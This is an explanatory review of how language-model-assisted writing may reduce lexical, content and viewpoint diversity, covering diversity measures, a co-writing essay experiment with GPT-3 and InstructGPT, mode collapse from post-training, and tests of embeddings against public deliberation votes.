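# Loss of lexical diversity and loss of viewpoint diversity in text influenced by language models

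## Wording, content and viewpoint, and how the variety of each is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of existing writing. People use these models to draft letters, correct essays, summarize documents and suggest ideas. Because many writers use the same few models, their texts may become more alike. Researchers call this homogenization, meaning a rise in the average similarity between texts by different authors.

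The harm done when texts become more similar depends on in what way they are similar. Job applications that all open with the same sentence are dull to read. It is more serious if an unpopular objection disappears from the replies to a public consultation, because whoever reads them will not learn that anybody objects.

Suppose a town council asks residents whether it should close the main street to cars on Saturdays. One resident writes, "The shops will lose customers." Another writes, "Traders can expect their takings to fall." They make much the same point in different words, which adds to *lexical diversity*, the variety of words and phrases. A third resident makes a new point, that ambulances will have to take a longer route. This adds to *content diversity*, the variety of ideas, points or claims in a set of texts, whatever their wording. All three oppose the closure. A fourth writes,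 "The shops will gain customers." She changes only one word of the first resident's sentence but takes the opposite side, which adds to *viewpoint diversity*, the variety of positions on a question and of the reasons for them.

Content and viewpoint overlap. The remark about ambulances, for example, is both a new claim and a new reason. But a letter can also include content that takes no position, such as a history of the street or a joke about parking. A *minority view* is a position or claim that few of the people studied hold, or that appears in few of the texts.

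Measuring diversity requires deciding what to count. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) adopts a scheme that Stirling devised for use across ecology, economics and other fields, which sorts the elements of a set into categories. For vocabulary, the elements are all the words in a text, counting repeats, and the categories are the distinct words. For opinion, the elements may be letters about an issue and the categories "for" and "against". Diversity then has three components: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the elements spread over them) and disparity (how much the categories differ from one another). In 188 language-processing papers that measure diversity, Estève and colleagues found about 80 measures under more than 100 names, and sometimes one name for two different calculations.

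### Words and phrases

The simplest measure of vocabulary variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The shops need the cars and the cars need the shops" has eleven words, five of them different, so its ratio is 0.45. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because every writer has to reuse words like "the" and "and". A long letter by someone with a large vocabulary can therefore score lower than a postcard by someone with a small one.

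Two corrections are common. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) is the average of the ratios for words 1 to 100, words 2 to 101 and so on to the end of the text. The window can be another width, as long as it is the same for every text. The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is the average number of words it takes for repetition to lower the ratio to a fixed level, normally 0.72. McCarthy and Jarvis (2010) tested MTLD against its main competitors in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D*.

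To calculate MTLD, a program starts at the first word and updates the ratio with each further word. When the ratio reaches 0.72, the program adds one to a count of "factors", resets the ratio and begins again at the next word. Any words left over at the end count as a fraction of a factor, from 0 if none of them repeats to nearly 1 if their ratio is almost down to 0.72. The program divides the number of words in the text by the number of factors, does the same from the last word back to the first, and averages the two results. A letter of 340 words with 4 factors forwards and 4.25 backwards scores (85 + 80) / 2, or 82.5 words. Very short texts give unstable values. *Reviews Matter* (2018), which applied MTLD to more than 28 million chapters of fan fiction, and *PSI-Bench* (2026), which applied it to conversations with simulated patients, both left out anything under 100 words.

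In *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, Bestgen finds that corrected indices solve the problem of text length, but their scores still depend on the size of the text window they use. Two researchers who choose different windows may therefore get different results for the same texts. McCarthy and Jarvis advised considering several indices together rather than relying on one.

Repeated phrases are usually better evidence of homogenization than repeated words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the share of unique n-grams is the number of different runs divided by the total number of runs. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) join all the texts in a set into one string, calculate this share for runs of one, two, three and four words, and add the four results, so a set with no repetition would score 4. Text length affects this score too.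 In a sample of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the full articles, averaging about 452 words, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences scored 3.04, even though the same journalists wrote both. Shaib and colleagues conclude that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) reduce the problem by drawing 40,000 n-grams from every set.

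### One text or many

MATTR and MTLD measure *within-text diversity*, the variety inside a single text. Homogenization concerns *across-text diversity*, the variety between texts by different authors. Either can be high while the other is low. If ten residents send the council the same richly worded letter, each letter has a high MTLD but there is no variety between them. If each resident instead writes about a different grievance in repetitive language, the letters have little in common even though every MTLD is low.

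The share of unique n-grams in a pooled set mixes repetition within one author's text with repetition across authors. A phrase that one author uses ten times lowers the share as much as a phrase that ten authors use once each. Even so, Guo and colleagues preferred a pooled ratio to a moving average, because a short window can miss repetitions that lie far apart in a collection. They also distinguish a model's answers to many different requests from its repeated answers to a single request, and measure only the variety of answers to different requests. Replies to a consultation are more like repeated answers to a single request, and a model whose output varies between topics could still give nearly everyone the same letter on one topic.

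Other measures compare texts two at a time and average over the pairs. Rouge-L, originally used for scoring automatic summaries, measures the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, relative to the length of the texts. "The shops will lose customers" and "The shops will gain customers" share four words out of five and score 0.8. "The shops will lose customers" and "Traders can expect their takings to fall" score 0. These scores reflect how similar the wording is but not how similar the opinions are, since the first pair sets an opponent of the closure against a supporter and the second pair comes from two opponents.

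Embedding similarity is meant to compare the meaning of texts rather than their wording. A model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in space, and the similarity of two texts is usually the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Guo and colleagues measure "semantic" diversity, which comes closest to content diversity, as the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of sentences.

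In a comparison of six models on five tasks, from translation to story writing, lexical and semantic diversity were almost uncorrelated (−0.14). In story writing, models that had undergone instruction tuning and preference tuning (training on judgements of which answers are better) used a richer vocabulary than the untuned versions but expressed a narrower range of meanings. Measuring vocabulary alone would have shown a gain in diversity. Each task used a single collection of texts, so the exact figures may not carry over to other material.

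The average distance between embeddings is a fairly imprecise measure of diversity. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying one component of diversity at a time, for instance by increasing the number of topics from 10 to 50 in steps of ten. They checked whether each of 21 embedding-based measures ranked the sets in the right order. Average pairwise distance, the most widely used of these measures, had done well on simulated data, but on real sentences its average correlation with the true order dropped to about half. The best performer, a measure of the entropy of distances between texts, reached 0.88. None of the 21 responded only to variety, only to balance or only to disparity. A fall in such a score could therefore mean that some topics have disappeared, that one has come to dominate, or that all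 of them have become more similar.

Much also depends on the embedding. When Su and colleagues substituted a model that captures style, the measures no longer captured differences of meaning. Their categories were topics, such as prisons, and a measure that separates topics may not separate opinions within a topic. In letters about one street, for example, people who disagree will mention the same shops, cars and Saturdays. Researchers have tested whether measures can separate opinions within a topic, using comments from public deliberations.

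### Counting positions

The direct way to measure viewpoints is to read the texts, label them and count the labels. Labels may record a text's *stance* (for, against or neutral on a stated question) or each separate claim it makes. People or a language model can do the labelling, and both make mistakes. Labelling also takes far more effort than counting words, which is probably one reason word counts are so common.

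With the labels in place, one still needs a way to summarize them. A plain count of categories treats a position with one supporter like a position with a thousand. Ecologists, who have the same difficulty with rare species, often use an *effective number* instead: the number of equally common categories that would give the observed variety. The formula is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the texts in category i. The expression inside the brackets is the Shannon entropy, which is higher the harder it is to guess the category of a text picked at random. Four equally common positions give D = 4, two give D = 2, and unanimity gives D = 1.

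Jost and González-Oreja, in *Midiendo la diversidad biológica* ("measuring biological diversity"), place this index in a family with the formula (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)). When q = 0, the formula gives the number of categories, and as q rises, common categories count for more. As q approaches 1, the limit is the exponential of the entropy. They favour this measure because it is the only one in the family that weighs every category exactly by its share.

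### Ten letters about a street

Suppose ten residents write to the council, eight for the closure and two against. The entropy of viewpoints is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or 0.50, and the effective number of viewpoints is exp(0.50), or 1.65. Suppose also that each letter contains 20 phrases and, for simplicity, that no phrase occurs twice, so all 200 are different.

In version A, every resident has the same model polish their letter. The model puts the same 12 stock phrases into each letter, and each resident keeps 8 phrases of their own. The set now has 12 + 10 × 8 = 92 different phrases out of 200, so the share of unique phrases falls from 1.00 to 0.46. Nobody has changed sides, so the effective number is still 1.65.

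In version B, the model doesn't change anyone's vocabulary, but its suggestions turn the two opponents into supporters. Each former opponent writes the new letter in their own words and happens to repeat one phrase from a supporter's letter, so the set has 198 different phrases out of 200, a share of 0.99. All ten letters are now in favour, so the effective number is 1.

| | Share of unique phrases | For / against | Effective number of stances | Stances still present |
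|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 1.00 | 8 / 2 | 1.65 | 2 of 2 |
| Version A | 0.46 | 8 / 2 | 1.65 | 2 of 2 |
| Version B | 0.99 | 10 / 0 | 1.00 | 1 of 2 |

Judged by phrase counts alone, version A appears to have lost a great deal of variety and version B none. But the council would learn of the opposition only from version A.

The effective number works well in this example because two in ten is a sizeable minority. With 100 letters, 98 for and 2 against, the entropy is 0.098 and the effective number is 1.10. If the opposing view disappears, the effective number falls by 0.10 to 1. If two supporters switch sides instead, it rises to 1.18. The index therefore changes about as much when a view disappears as when two people change their minds, so the loss would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation.

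Average distance has the same weakness, even with a perfect embedding. Suppose two letters have distance 1 if they take opposite sides and 0 otherwise. Of the 4,950 pairs among the 100 letters, 196 have distance 1, so the average distance is 0.04 before the minority view disappears and 0 afterwards. Any index that weights views by how common they are will behave similarly, because a view in 2 per cent of the letters gets only about 2 per cent of the weight.

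Small minorities therefore also require a measure of *coverage of views*, the share of the views in a reference set that also appear in the texts under study. The reference set might be the letters as people wrote them, before a model was used to revise them. When the opponents disappear, coverage falls from 100 to 50 per cent, whether they were two in ten or two in a hundred. A plain count of positions would also fall, from two to one, but a count can stay level when one view replaces another. If the letters first contain objections about trade, ambulances and noise, and later about trade, ambulances and litter, the count stays at three but coverage is two thirds.

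Estève and colleagues group such percentages with measures that compare one set with another, and wonder whether these measure diversity or something related, such as difference. The comparison is useful here because the loss of a view is by definition a difference between two sets of texts.

Coverage also has drawbacks. It counts a view as present even if only one letter expresses it. A view can also go missing by chance. If 2 per cent of a large population hold a view, a random sample of 50 letters will omit it about 36 per cent of the time, even with no model involved, so the sets being compared should be the same size or the analyst should allow for the difference. Coverage also does not show that a view has become rarer unless it disappears. If a minority falls from 20 per cent to 2, coverage stays at 100 per cent while the effective number falls from 1.65 to 1.10. Each index can reveal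 changes that the other misses, which is a good reason to report both.

### The choice of features

The effective number of 1.65 depends on sorting the letters into "for" and "against". Sorting them by stance and main reason instead gives six categories and an effective number of 5.74, because the eight supporters give four reasons, with two letters for each (cleaner air, safer crossings, less noise, more trade), and the two opponents each give a different reason. If a model then steers all eight supporters towards the argument about trade, the effective number of reasons falls by two thirds, to 1.89, while the effective number of stances stays at 1.65.

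In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that diversity has a meaning only relative to the features one chooses to compare. In his example, "Man bites dog" is close in grammar to "Dog bites man" but closer in meaning to "Está loco", Spanish for "he is crazy". Neither comparison is the correct one in general. He proposes that the people a model affects should name the features that matter to them and score each text on every feature from 0 to 1.

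He tried this on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, asking it for a short, realistic love story about a nurse. He scored four features, two for the nurse's sex and two for the kind of couple. Over 201 stories, the average score was 0.99 for a different-sex couple, 0.00 for a same-sex couple and 0.02 for a male nurse. The stories were close to uniform on these features, but they could have differed enormously in plot or setting, which would need other features to measure.

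Researchers can give reasons for the features they choose to compare, so diversity need not be a matter of taste. A council deciding about a street, for example, needs to know the objections and has little use for a count of adjectives. There is still a risk that a researcher who is free to choose the features after seeing the texts can find or deny a loss at will. Estève and colleagues ask researchers to state what their elements and categories are, why they value diversity in the case at hand, and why they chose their measure. With those answers, a reader can at least tell whether a reported loss concerns phrases, reasons or sides.

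## Argumentative essays written with GPT-3 and InstructGPT

People who write with a language model still decide which suggestions to keep, so a repetitive model may not lead to repetitive essays. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports an experiment that tested whether it does, measuring both wording and content. The experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model trained only to continue text, with InstructGPT, a later model that OpenAI also trained to follow instructions, partly by preference tuning.

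### How the writers worked

Padmakumar and He hired 38 freelancers through Upwork. All were native English speakers in the United States with experience in writing or copy-editing. The essay questions came from a *New York Times* series for students and included whether schools should teach mindfulness and whether it is selfish to pursue risky sports like extreme mountain climbing.

In each session, a freelancer wrote three essays of about 300 words, each on a different topic. They wrote one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order. Each freelancer completed one to three sessions. This produced ten essays on each of ten topics in each condition, or 300 in all. Since the same people wrote under all three conditions, differences between the conditions are unlikely to come from differences between the writers.

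When writing with a model, the freelancers could press the Tab key to see five possible continuations of their text, each about a sentence long. They could accept one and edit it, or reject all five. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay, and the instructions encouraged them to ask more often. On average they asked about nine times and accepted a suggestion in about 70 per cent of cases.

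The software logged every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could tell which characters came from the writer and which from the model. InstructGPT supplied 32 per cent of the characters and GPT-3 supplied 36 per cent. Writers therefore relied on the two models about equally, which makes the models' effects easier to compare. Both models ran with high randomness. With less randomness, the suggestions would probably have been more alike.

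### From essays to key points

Padmakumar and He measured diversity of wording as the share of unique n-grams in all 100 essays of a condition. To compare content in units smaller than whole essays, they had another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, summarize each essay as a list of simple, distinct key points. An essay about screen time, for example, yielded "Social media can be used for educational purposes" and "Limiting screen time may not be effective in the long run". The average essay had 6.86 key points, with no significant difference between the conditions.

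They then grouped the key points to count the distinct ones. The program starts with each key point in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until the closest remaining pair is further apart than a chosen threshold. The distance between two key points is 1 minus their Rouge-L score, which depends on how many words they share in the same order. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their least similar members. With a threshold of 0.6, any two key points in a cluster therefore have a Rouge-L score of at least 0.4.

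The measure of content diversity is the share of unique key points, which is the number of clusters divided by the number of key points. For example, if ten essays yield 70 key points in 63 clusters, the share is 0.90.

They also calculated a homogenization score for each essay, which is its average similarity to the other nine essays on the same topic in the same condition. They calculated one version by comparing the full essays and another by comparing the essays' lists of key points.

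### Words, phrases and points

Different writers made more similar key points when they wrote with InstructGPT. The average Rouge-L similarity was 0.1536 for essays written alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. The InstructGPT average differed significantly from the other two, but the GPT-3 average did not differ significantly from the average for writing alone. The shares of unique words, phrases and key points were also lowest with InstructGPT.

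| | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Change from alone to InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique single words | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.115 | −3.4% |
| Unique two-word phrases | 0.602 | 0.585 | 0.579 | −3.8% |
| Unique five-word phrases | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.977 | −1.4% |
| Unique key points (threshold 0.6) | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.877 | −6.8% |
| Similarity of key points (Rouge-L) | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 | +8.1% |

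Text length doesn't explain the losses of diversity with InstructGPT. Essays written with it were slightly shorter than the ones people wrote alone (368 words against 376), which should have raised their share of unique words.

The share of unique words fell by 0.003 with GPT-3 and by 0.004 with InstructGPT, while the share of unique key points fell by 0.014 and 0.064, respectively. Measuring only vocabulary would therefore have made the two models' effects look similar.

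Whether content or wording lost more diversity depends on the measure. In relative terms, the share of unique key points fell twice as much as the share of unique words and nearly five times as much as the share of unique five-word phrases, which seems to show that content lost more. But repetition grew by a larger factor among five-word phrases (2.6, from 0.9 to 2.3 per cent) than among key points (2.1, from 5.9 to 12.3 per cent). Long phrases are nearly all unique to begin with, so their unique share has little room to fall. The relative fall in unique key points also depends on the threshold, ranging from 3.3 per cent at 0.5 to 9.0 per cent at 0.8.

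The 100 essays in each condition contained nearly 690 key points in total. At the 0.6 threshold, about 645 of these were distinct when people wrote alone and about 600 when they wrote with InstructGPT, a loss of fewer than 50.

The loss of key points is probably not due to chance. To compare two conditions, Padmakumar and He pooled their essays and split them at random into two equal groups 1,000 times. When they compared InstructGPT with either of the other conditions, fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits produced a gap as large as the real one.

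The results for single topics are much weaker. Padmakumar and He write that InstructGPT significantly raised the homogenization of key points on six of the ten topics, but the p-values they report comparing InstructGPT with writing alone are below 0.05 on only five topics with Rouge-L and four with an alternative similarity score. With Rouge-L, GPT-3 also differs significantly from writing alone on five topics, although it had no significant effect overall. The test is probably too lenient, because the similarity between two essays counts toward both of their scores, and a t-test assumes that the scores are independent.

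### The source of the repetition

InstructGPT could make essays more alike by supplying similar text to different writers or by changing what people write themselves. Padmakumar and He used the keystroke records to separate these two effects.

The five continuations that InstructGPT offered in response to a single request had an average Rouge-L similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3. In the finished essays, the five-word phrases that people typed themselves followed the same distribution whether they had written alone, with GPT-3 or with InstructGPT. The most common phrases made up a larger share of the text that came from InstructGPT.

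To trace where the content came from, Padmakumar and He matched each key point to the sentence in the essay it most resembled. They attributed the point to the model if the model had supplied more than half of that sentence's characters. In the median essay, about 40 per cent of the points came from the model, but the share ranged from none to all. The points from InstructGPT were more alike than those from GPT-3, while the writers' own points were about equally alike with either model. Padmakumar and He conclude that the loss of diversity came mainly from text that InstructGPT contributed, and that people's own choice of words and arguments hardly changed.

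The conclusion is stronger for phrases than for arguments. In a footnote, Padmakumar and He explain that they could not compare the points writers contributed to co-written essays with the points in essays written without a model. Writers contribute only some of the points in a co-written essay, and this alone makes their points vary more from essay to essay. Comparing GPT-3 with InstructGPT would not reveal any change that both models cause.

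Keystrokes also record whether the writer or the model entered a piece of text, but the idea may have come from the other. A point counts as the writer's if they reject a suggestion and then make the same point in their own words. It may count as the model's if the writer begins a sentence with a clear argument in mind and lets the model finish it. The sessions were also short, and Padmakumar and He note that people who use a model repeatedly may come to write differently.

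### Why preference tuning narrows output

A base model imitates the mixture of texts it learned from. If 60 per cent of the relevant texts support paying college athletes and 40 per cent oppose it, a well-trained base model that continues many essays on the subject will produce roughly the same split.

Preference tuning gives the model a different goal. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and a second program learns to predict their choices as a numerical score. The language model is then trained to raise its average score, which it can maximize by always giving the highest-scoring answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this goal is enough to narrow a model's output, even when several answers are valid.

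Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training works perfectly, the probability of an answer y is then

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where p₀(y) is its probability in the original model, r(y) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that the answer in favour of paying athletes scores 1 point higher than the answer against. The odds in its favour rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, and the split goes from 60:40 to 92:8. A modest preference among the judges has nearly removed the less popular answer in spite of the penalty.

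Judges can have this effect without disliking any opinion. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to prefer answers that a base model rates as likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. In a simple case where the score is α times the logarithm of p₀, the formula becomes p ∝ p₀^(1 + α/β), which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. If α equals β, the formula squares the original probabilities, and a split of 80:20 becomes 94:6.

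Preference tuning may not account for the whole difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. OpenAI also used supervised fine-tuning to train InstructGPT, a stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute much of the loss of variety in meaning to this stage, because the examples are far less varied than the text a base model learns from. They propose labelling the original training documents by content and using varied labels to steer the finished model. By their measure, this reduced the loss to a sixth. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity depending on the model and the examples.

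In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how each stage of post-training affected diversity in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish every intermediate version. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. In the version for general instructions, supervised fine-tuning removed 38 per cent of the base model's diversity. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate scoring program, removed another 23 per cent. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, removed 5 per cent.

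A second version, which reasons at length before answering, was trained on the output of only two other models. It lost 62 per cent of its diversity at the supervised stage and only 4 per cent at the preference stage, when less diversity remained. Preference tuning therefore does cause narrowing, but how much depends on the earlier training.

Karouzos and colleagues also found that diversity of vocabulary and diversity of meaning often moved in opposite directions. On story prompts, the reasoning model's lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Guo and colleagues had found a similar divergence in stories. In the essay experiment, diversity fell in words, phrases and key points alike, but less varied wording in other models isn't enough to infer less varied content.

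### Variety that is worth having

Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes and nonsense, and losing that part does no harm. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore propose a measure called effective semantic diversity, which counts only outputs that are both usable and different in meaning.

They first applied it to computer programs, where both conditions are easy to check. Each of 108 prompts described an input and let the model decide what to do with it. A program counted as valid if it returned a result on every test input without an error. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same results on all the inputs, however different their code looked. The score is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number of attempts, 32 for each prompt.

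Suppose one model writes 10 valid programs in 32 attempts, 9 of them distinct, and another writes 30 in the same number of attempts, 15 of them distinct. The first rarely repeats itself and scores 9/32, or 0.28. Half of the second model's valid programs are duplicates, but it scores 15/32, or 0.47.

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models wrote code with less varied wording and structure than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and that their valid programs included more duplicates. But so many more of the preference-tuned models' programs worked that they produced more distinct valid programs in total.

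There is no such test of validity or sameness for ordinary text, so they had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each text and the similarity of each pair on scales from 0 to 1. A pair's diversity score is the product of the two quality ratings and 1 minus the similarity. Two poor essays with quality 0.3 and similarity 0.1 score 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.08. Two good essays with quality 0.8 and similarity 0.6 score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.26. The good pair gets the higher diversity score even though its essays are much more alike.

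Shypula and colleagues based one of their tests on ten argumentative prompts from the collection that accompanies CoAuthor, the writing software in Padmakumar and He's experiment. Preference-tuned models were about as varied in wording as models with supervised fine-tuning alone (p = 0.92), but GPT-4.1 mini rated the preference-tuned models' essays as much more alike, by 1.9 standard deviations. When the score also took quality into account, the preference-tuned models had a small advantage of about half a standard deviation (p = 0.03). Shypula and colleagues warn that ratings by a language model are hard to interpret and that a model may earn high ratings without deserving them.

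Shypula and colleagues show that lower diversity in a model's output can be compatible with a larger supply of useful answers. It's less clear that this helps explain the loss of diversity in the co-written essays. Experienced writers produced all of those essays and approved any text the model contributed. Padmakumar and He rated ten essays from each condition for relevance, grammar and depth of discussion and found no clear differences. Depth, for example, averaged 3.95 for essays written alone and 3.80 for those written with InstructGPT. Ten essays are a small sample, but there is no sign in the ratings that the missing key points were the bad ones.

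Weighting by quality also makes more sense for some purposes than others. It suits a novelist looking for a plot, who can ignore useless suggestions. But in a public consultation, a score that gives an objection little weight because of its spelling mistakes would hide a view that the council needs to hear.

### From key points to opinions

Padmakumar and He consider the loss of key points more worrying than the loss of vocabulary, and they connect it with the need to protect the perspectives of under-represented groups. But their results don't show a loss of perspectives. They never counted how many writers took each side of a question, and their measure of content is a poor substitute for that count because it compares words.

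Opposite answers can look almost identical, as with the letters about shops losing or gaining customers. "It is selfish to pursue risky sports" and "It is not selfish to pursue risky sports" have a distance of only 0.07, so the program would count the disagreement as a repetition at every threshold that Padmakumar and He report. The share of unique key points could therefore fall even if no opinions were lost, and it could also stay high while everyone came to agree.

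The phrases that became more common with InstructGPT make the first possibility a real concern. Two of the most frequent, "selfish to pursue risky sports" (11 times) and "on animal welfare when humans" (12 times), come from the essay questions. Writers can restate the question whether they answer yes or no. If the summaries kept this wording, the repetition would have lowered both the phrase count and the count of key points, so the two results would partly measure the same thing.

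Padmakumar and He repeated the analysis with BertScore, which uses embeddings to match each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, so "risky sports" and "dangerous hobbies" can count as close in meaning. The share of unique key points still fell. At a threshold of 0.3, for example, it was 0.805 when people wrote alone and 0.730 when they wrote with InstructGPT. The loss is therefore less likely to be only repeated wording. But shared phrases also raise BertScore, and a sentence and its negation share nearly all their words. Tests on comments from public deliberations confirm that embeddings often don't capture which side a text is on.

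Karouzos and colleagues tried to measure disagreement more directly, using a classifier that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. They applied it to answers on contested questions of value. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the distance between embeddings fell by 78 per cent, but contradictions between the answers still outweighed agreement. The version for general instructions also lost much of its variety in embeddings, and its contradictions no longer outweighed agreement. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the reasoning model was expressing different positions or was incoherent. They say that their measures detect narrowing but cannot identify which perspectives are lost.

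The essay experiment therefore provides no evidence either way on whether any opinions disappeared. Six of the ten questions can be answered yes or no, and Padmakumar and He have released the essays, so a reader could label the positions and compare the conditions. Later experiments count the positions taken in other essays. Here, each condition has only ten essays per question, so a view held by one writer in ten would be missing from a condition about 35 per cent of the time by chance. Pooling the six questions would give 60 essays per condition, which might be enough to detect a large shift towards "yes" or "no" but not the loss of a rare opinion on any one question.

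## Public deliberation comments as a test of similarity scores

To test whether a similarity score reflects people's opinions, researchers need evidence of those opinions from outside the texts. Online platforms for public deliberation collect such evidence, because participants write comments and vote on each other's. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) uses the votes to check whether people endorse the statements that score as most similar to their own.

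### Comments with votes

The 11 datasets come from three sources. On Polis, participants write short comments on a public question and vote on other people's. On Remesh, they answer a question in their own words and then vote on other answers. The remaining datasets are surveys from research on generative social choice, in which a language model drafts statements meant to represent a group's opinions. Participants in those surveys wrote their views and rated the drafts.

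| Source | Topics | Participants | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Seattle's minimum wage, Brexit, electoral reform in Canada, universal basic income in New Zealand, a conversation in Bowling Green | 280 | Agree, disagree or pass |
| Remesh | Campus protests, foreign intervention, the right to assemble | 882 | Agree or disagree |
| Generative social choice | Abortion (two surveys), personalization of chatbots | 300 | Rating from 0 to 6 |

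Blair and colleagues turned the votes into about 1.46 million triplets, each containing a participant's own text, a statement the participant rated higher and one they rated lower. Suppose a resident wrote "The shops will lose customers", agreed with "Traders can expect their takings to fall" and disagreed with "The shops will gain customers". An embedding ranks this triplet correctly if it places the resident's text closer to the statement about traders than to the last one. Random guessing would rank about half of the triplets correctly.

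Bowling Green supplies 93 per cent of the triplets, so Blair and colleagues calculate the accuracy for each dataset separately and average the 11 results. This gives the small datasets a lot of influence. The Brexit conversation, with 11 participants, counts as much as the one about campus protests, with 298.

They tested 25 existing encoders, the models that turn texts into embeddings. The best one ranked 65.2 per cent of the triplets correctly. Su and colleagues based their main comparison of diversity measures on all-MiniLM-L6, which ranked only 55.7 per cent correctly, so an encoder that registers differences of topic can still predict agreement only slightly better than chance. Even StanceAware-SBERT, whose developers trained it to separate opposing opinions, reached only 58.5 per cent.

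Similarity does carry some information about opinion. Blair and colleagues sorted the statements each person voted on in Polis and Remesh into fifths by their similarity to that person's own text. Approval of the most similar fifth was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than of the least similar fifth, depending on the encoder.

### The two parts of a cosine score

This relationship could arise because the embeddings capture opinions, or because people who agree tend to use the same words. To distinguish these explanations, Blair and colleagues split the cosine similarity into a part due to stance and a part due to everything else.

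On a given topic, they assume, opinions differ along only a few of the many directions in the embedding space. Every embedding then has a stance part, which lies along those directions, and a remainder, which reflects wording, style and subject. The two are at right angles, so for embeddings of length 1 the cosine is a simple sum:

cos(a, x) = ⟨a_S, x_S⟩ + ⟨a_W, x_W⟩.

Here a is the participant's text, x is another statement, S marks the stance part, and W marks the remainder. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The cosine weights both terms equally, although only the first is related to agreement.

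In ordinary comments, the two terms often rise and fall together. Opponents of closing a street to cars may write about traders and deliveries, while supporters write about children and clean air. A score that depended entirely on vocabulary would predict votes on such comments fairly well. Finding out which term accounts for the score requires texts that express different opinions in similar words, or the same opinion in different words.

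### A reversed sentence and a paraphrase

Blair and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o produce such texts by rewriting real participants' statements. For each statement, it wrote a distractor, which keeps the wording but reverses the opinion, and a match, which keeps the opinion but changes the wording. They call the original statement, its distractor and its match a hard triplet.

One of the original statements is that something should be "legal" and that "religion has no place in politics" if people want to be free. The distractor is the same text with "legal" changed to "illegal" and "no place" changed to "a place". The match reads, "To ensure true freedom, it's crucial that legislation remains secular, without religious influence." With the encoder sentence-T5-XL, the original has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the distractor and 0.82 with the match, so the statement that the original's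 author would presumably reject scores as more similar.

The true split of these scores between stance and wording is unknown, but made-up numbers show how the ranking can go wrong. Suppose stance contributes −0.05 to the distractor's score and +0.05 to the match's. Wording must then contribute 0.92 to the distractor's score and 0.77 to the match's. The distractor scores 0.05 higher overall because its 0.15 lead on wording is larger than the match's 0.10 lead on stance.

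The 875 hard triplets gave these results for the four encoders that Blair and colleagues examined most closely:

| Encoder | Correct on natural triplets | Correct on hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

An accuracy of 48.3 per cent is about what guessing would achieve, and 6.3 per cent is much worse. It means the reversed statement scored higher in about 94 cases out of 100. Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent success on natural triplets came almost entirely from wording that happens to correlate with opinion.

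GPT-4o wrote the hard triplets to be difficult, so the accuracies don't show how often these encoders would err on ordinary comments. Its instructions were to reuse as much of the original's wording as possible in the distractor and as little as possible in the match. When Blair and colleagues used the same prompt on 2,000 other statements, the average word overlap with the original was 0.70 for distractors and 0.12 for matches. (Overlap here is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together.) People rarely contradict each other by repeating a sentence with one word changed. In the training data for *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026), the average overlap between ordinary pairs of arguments was only 0.09.

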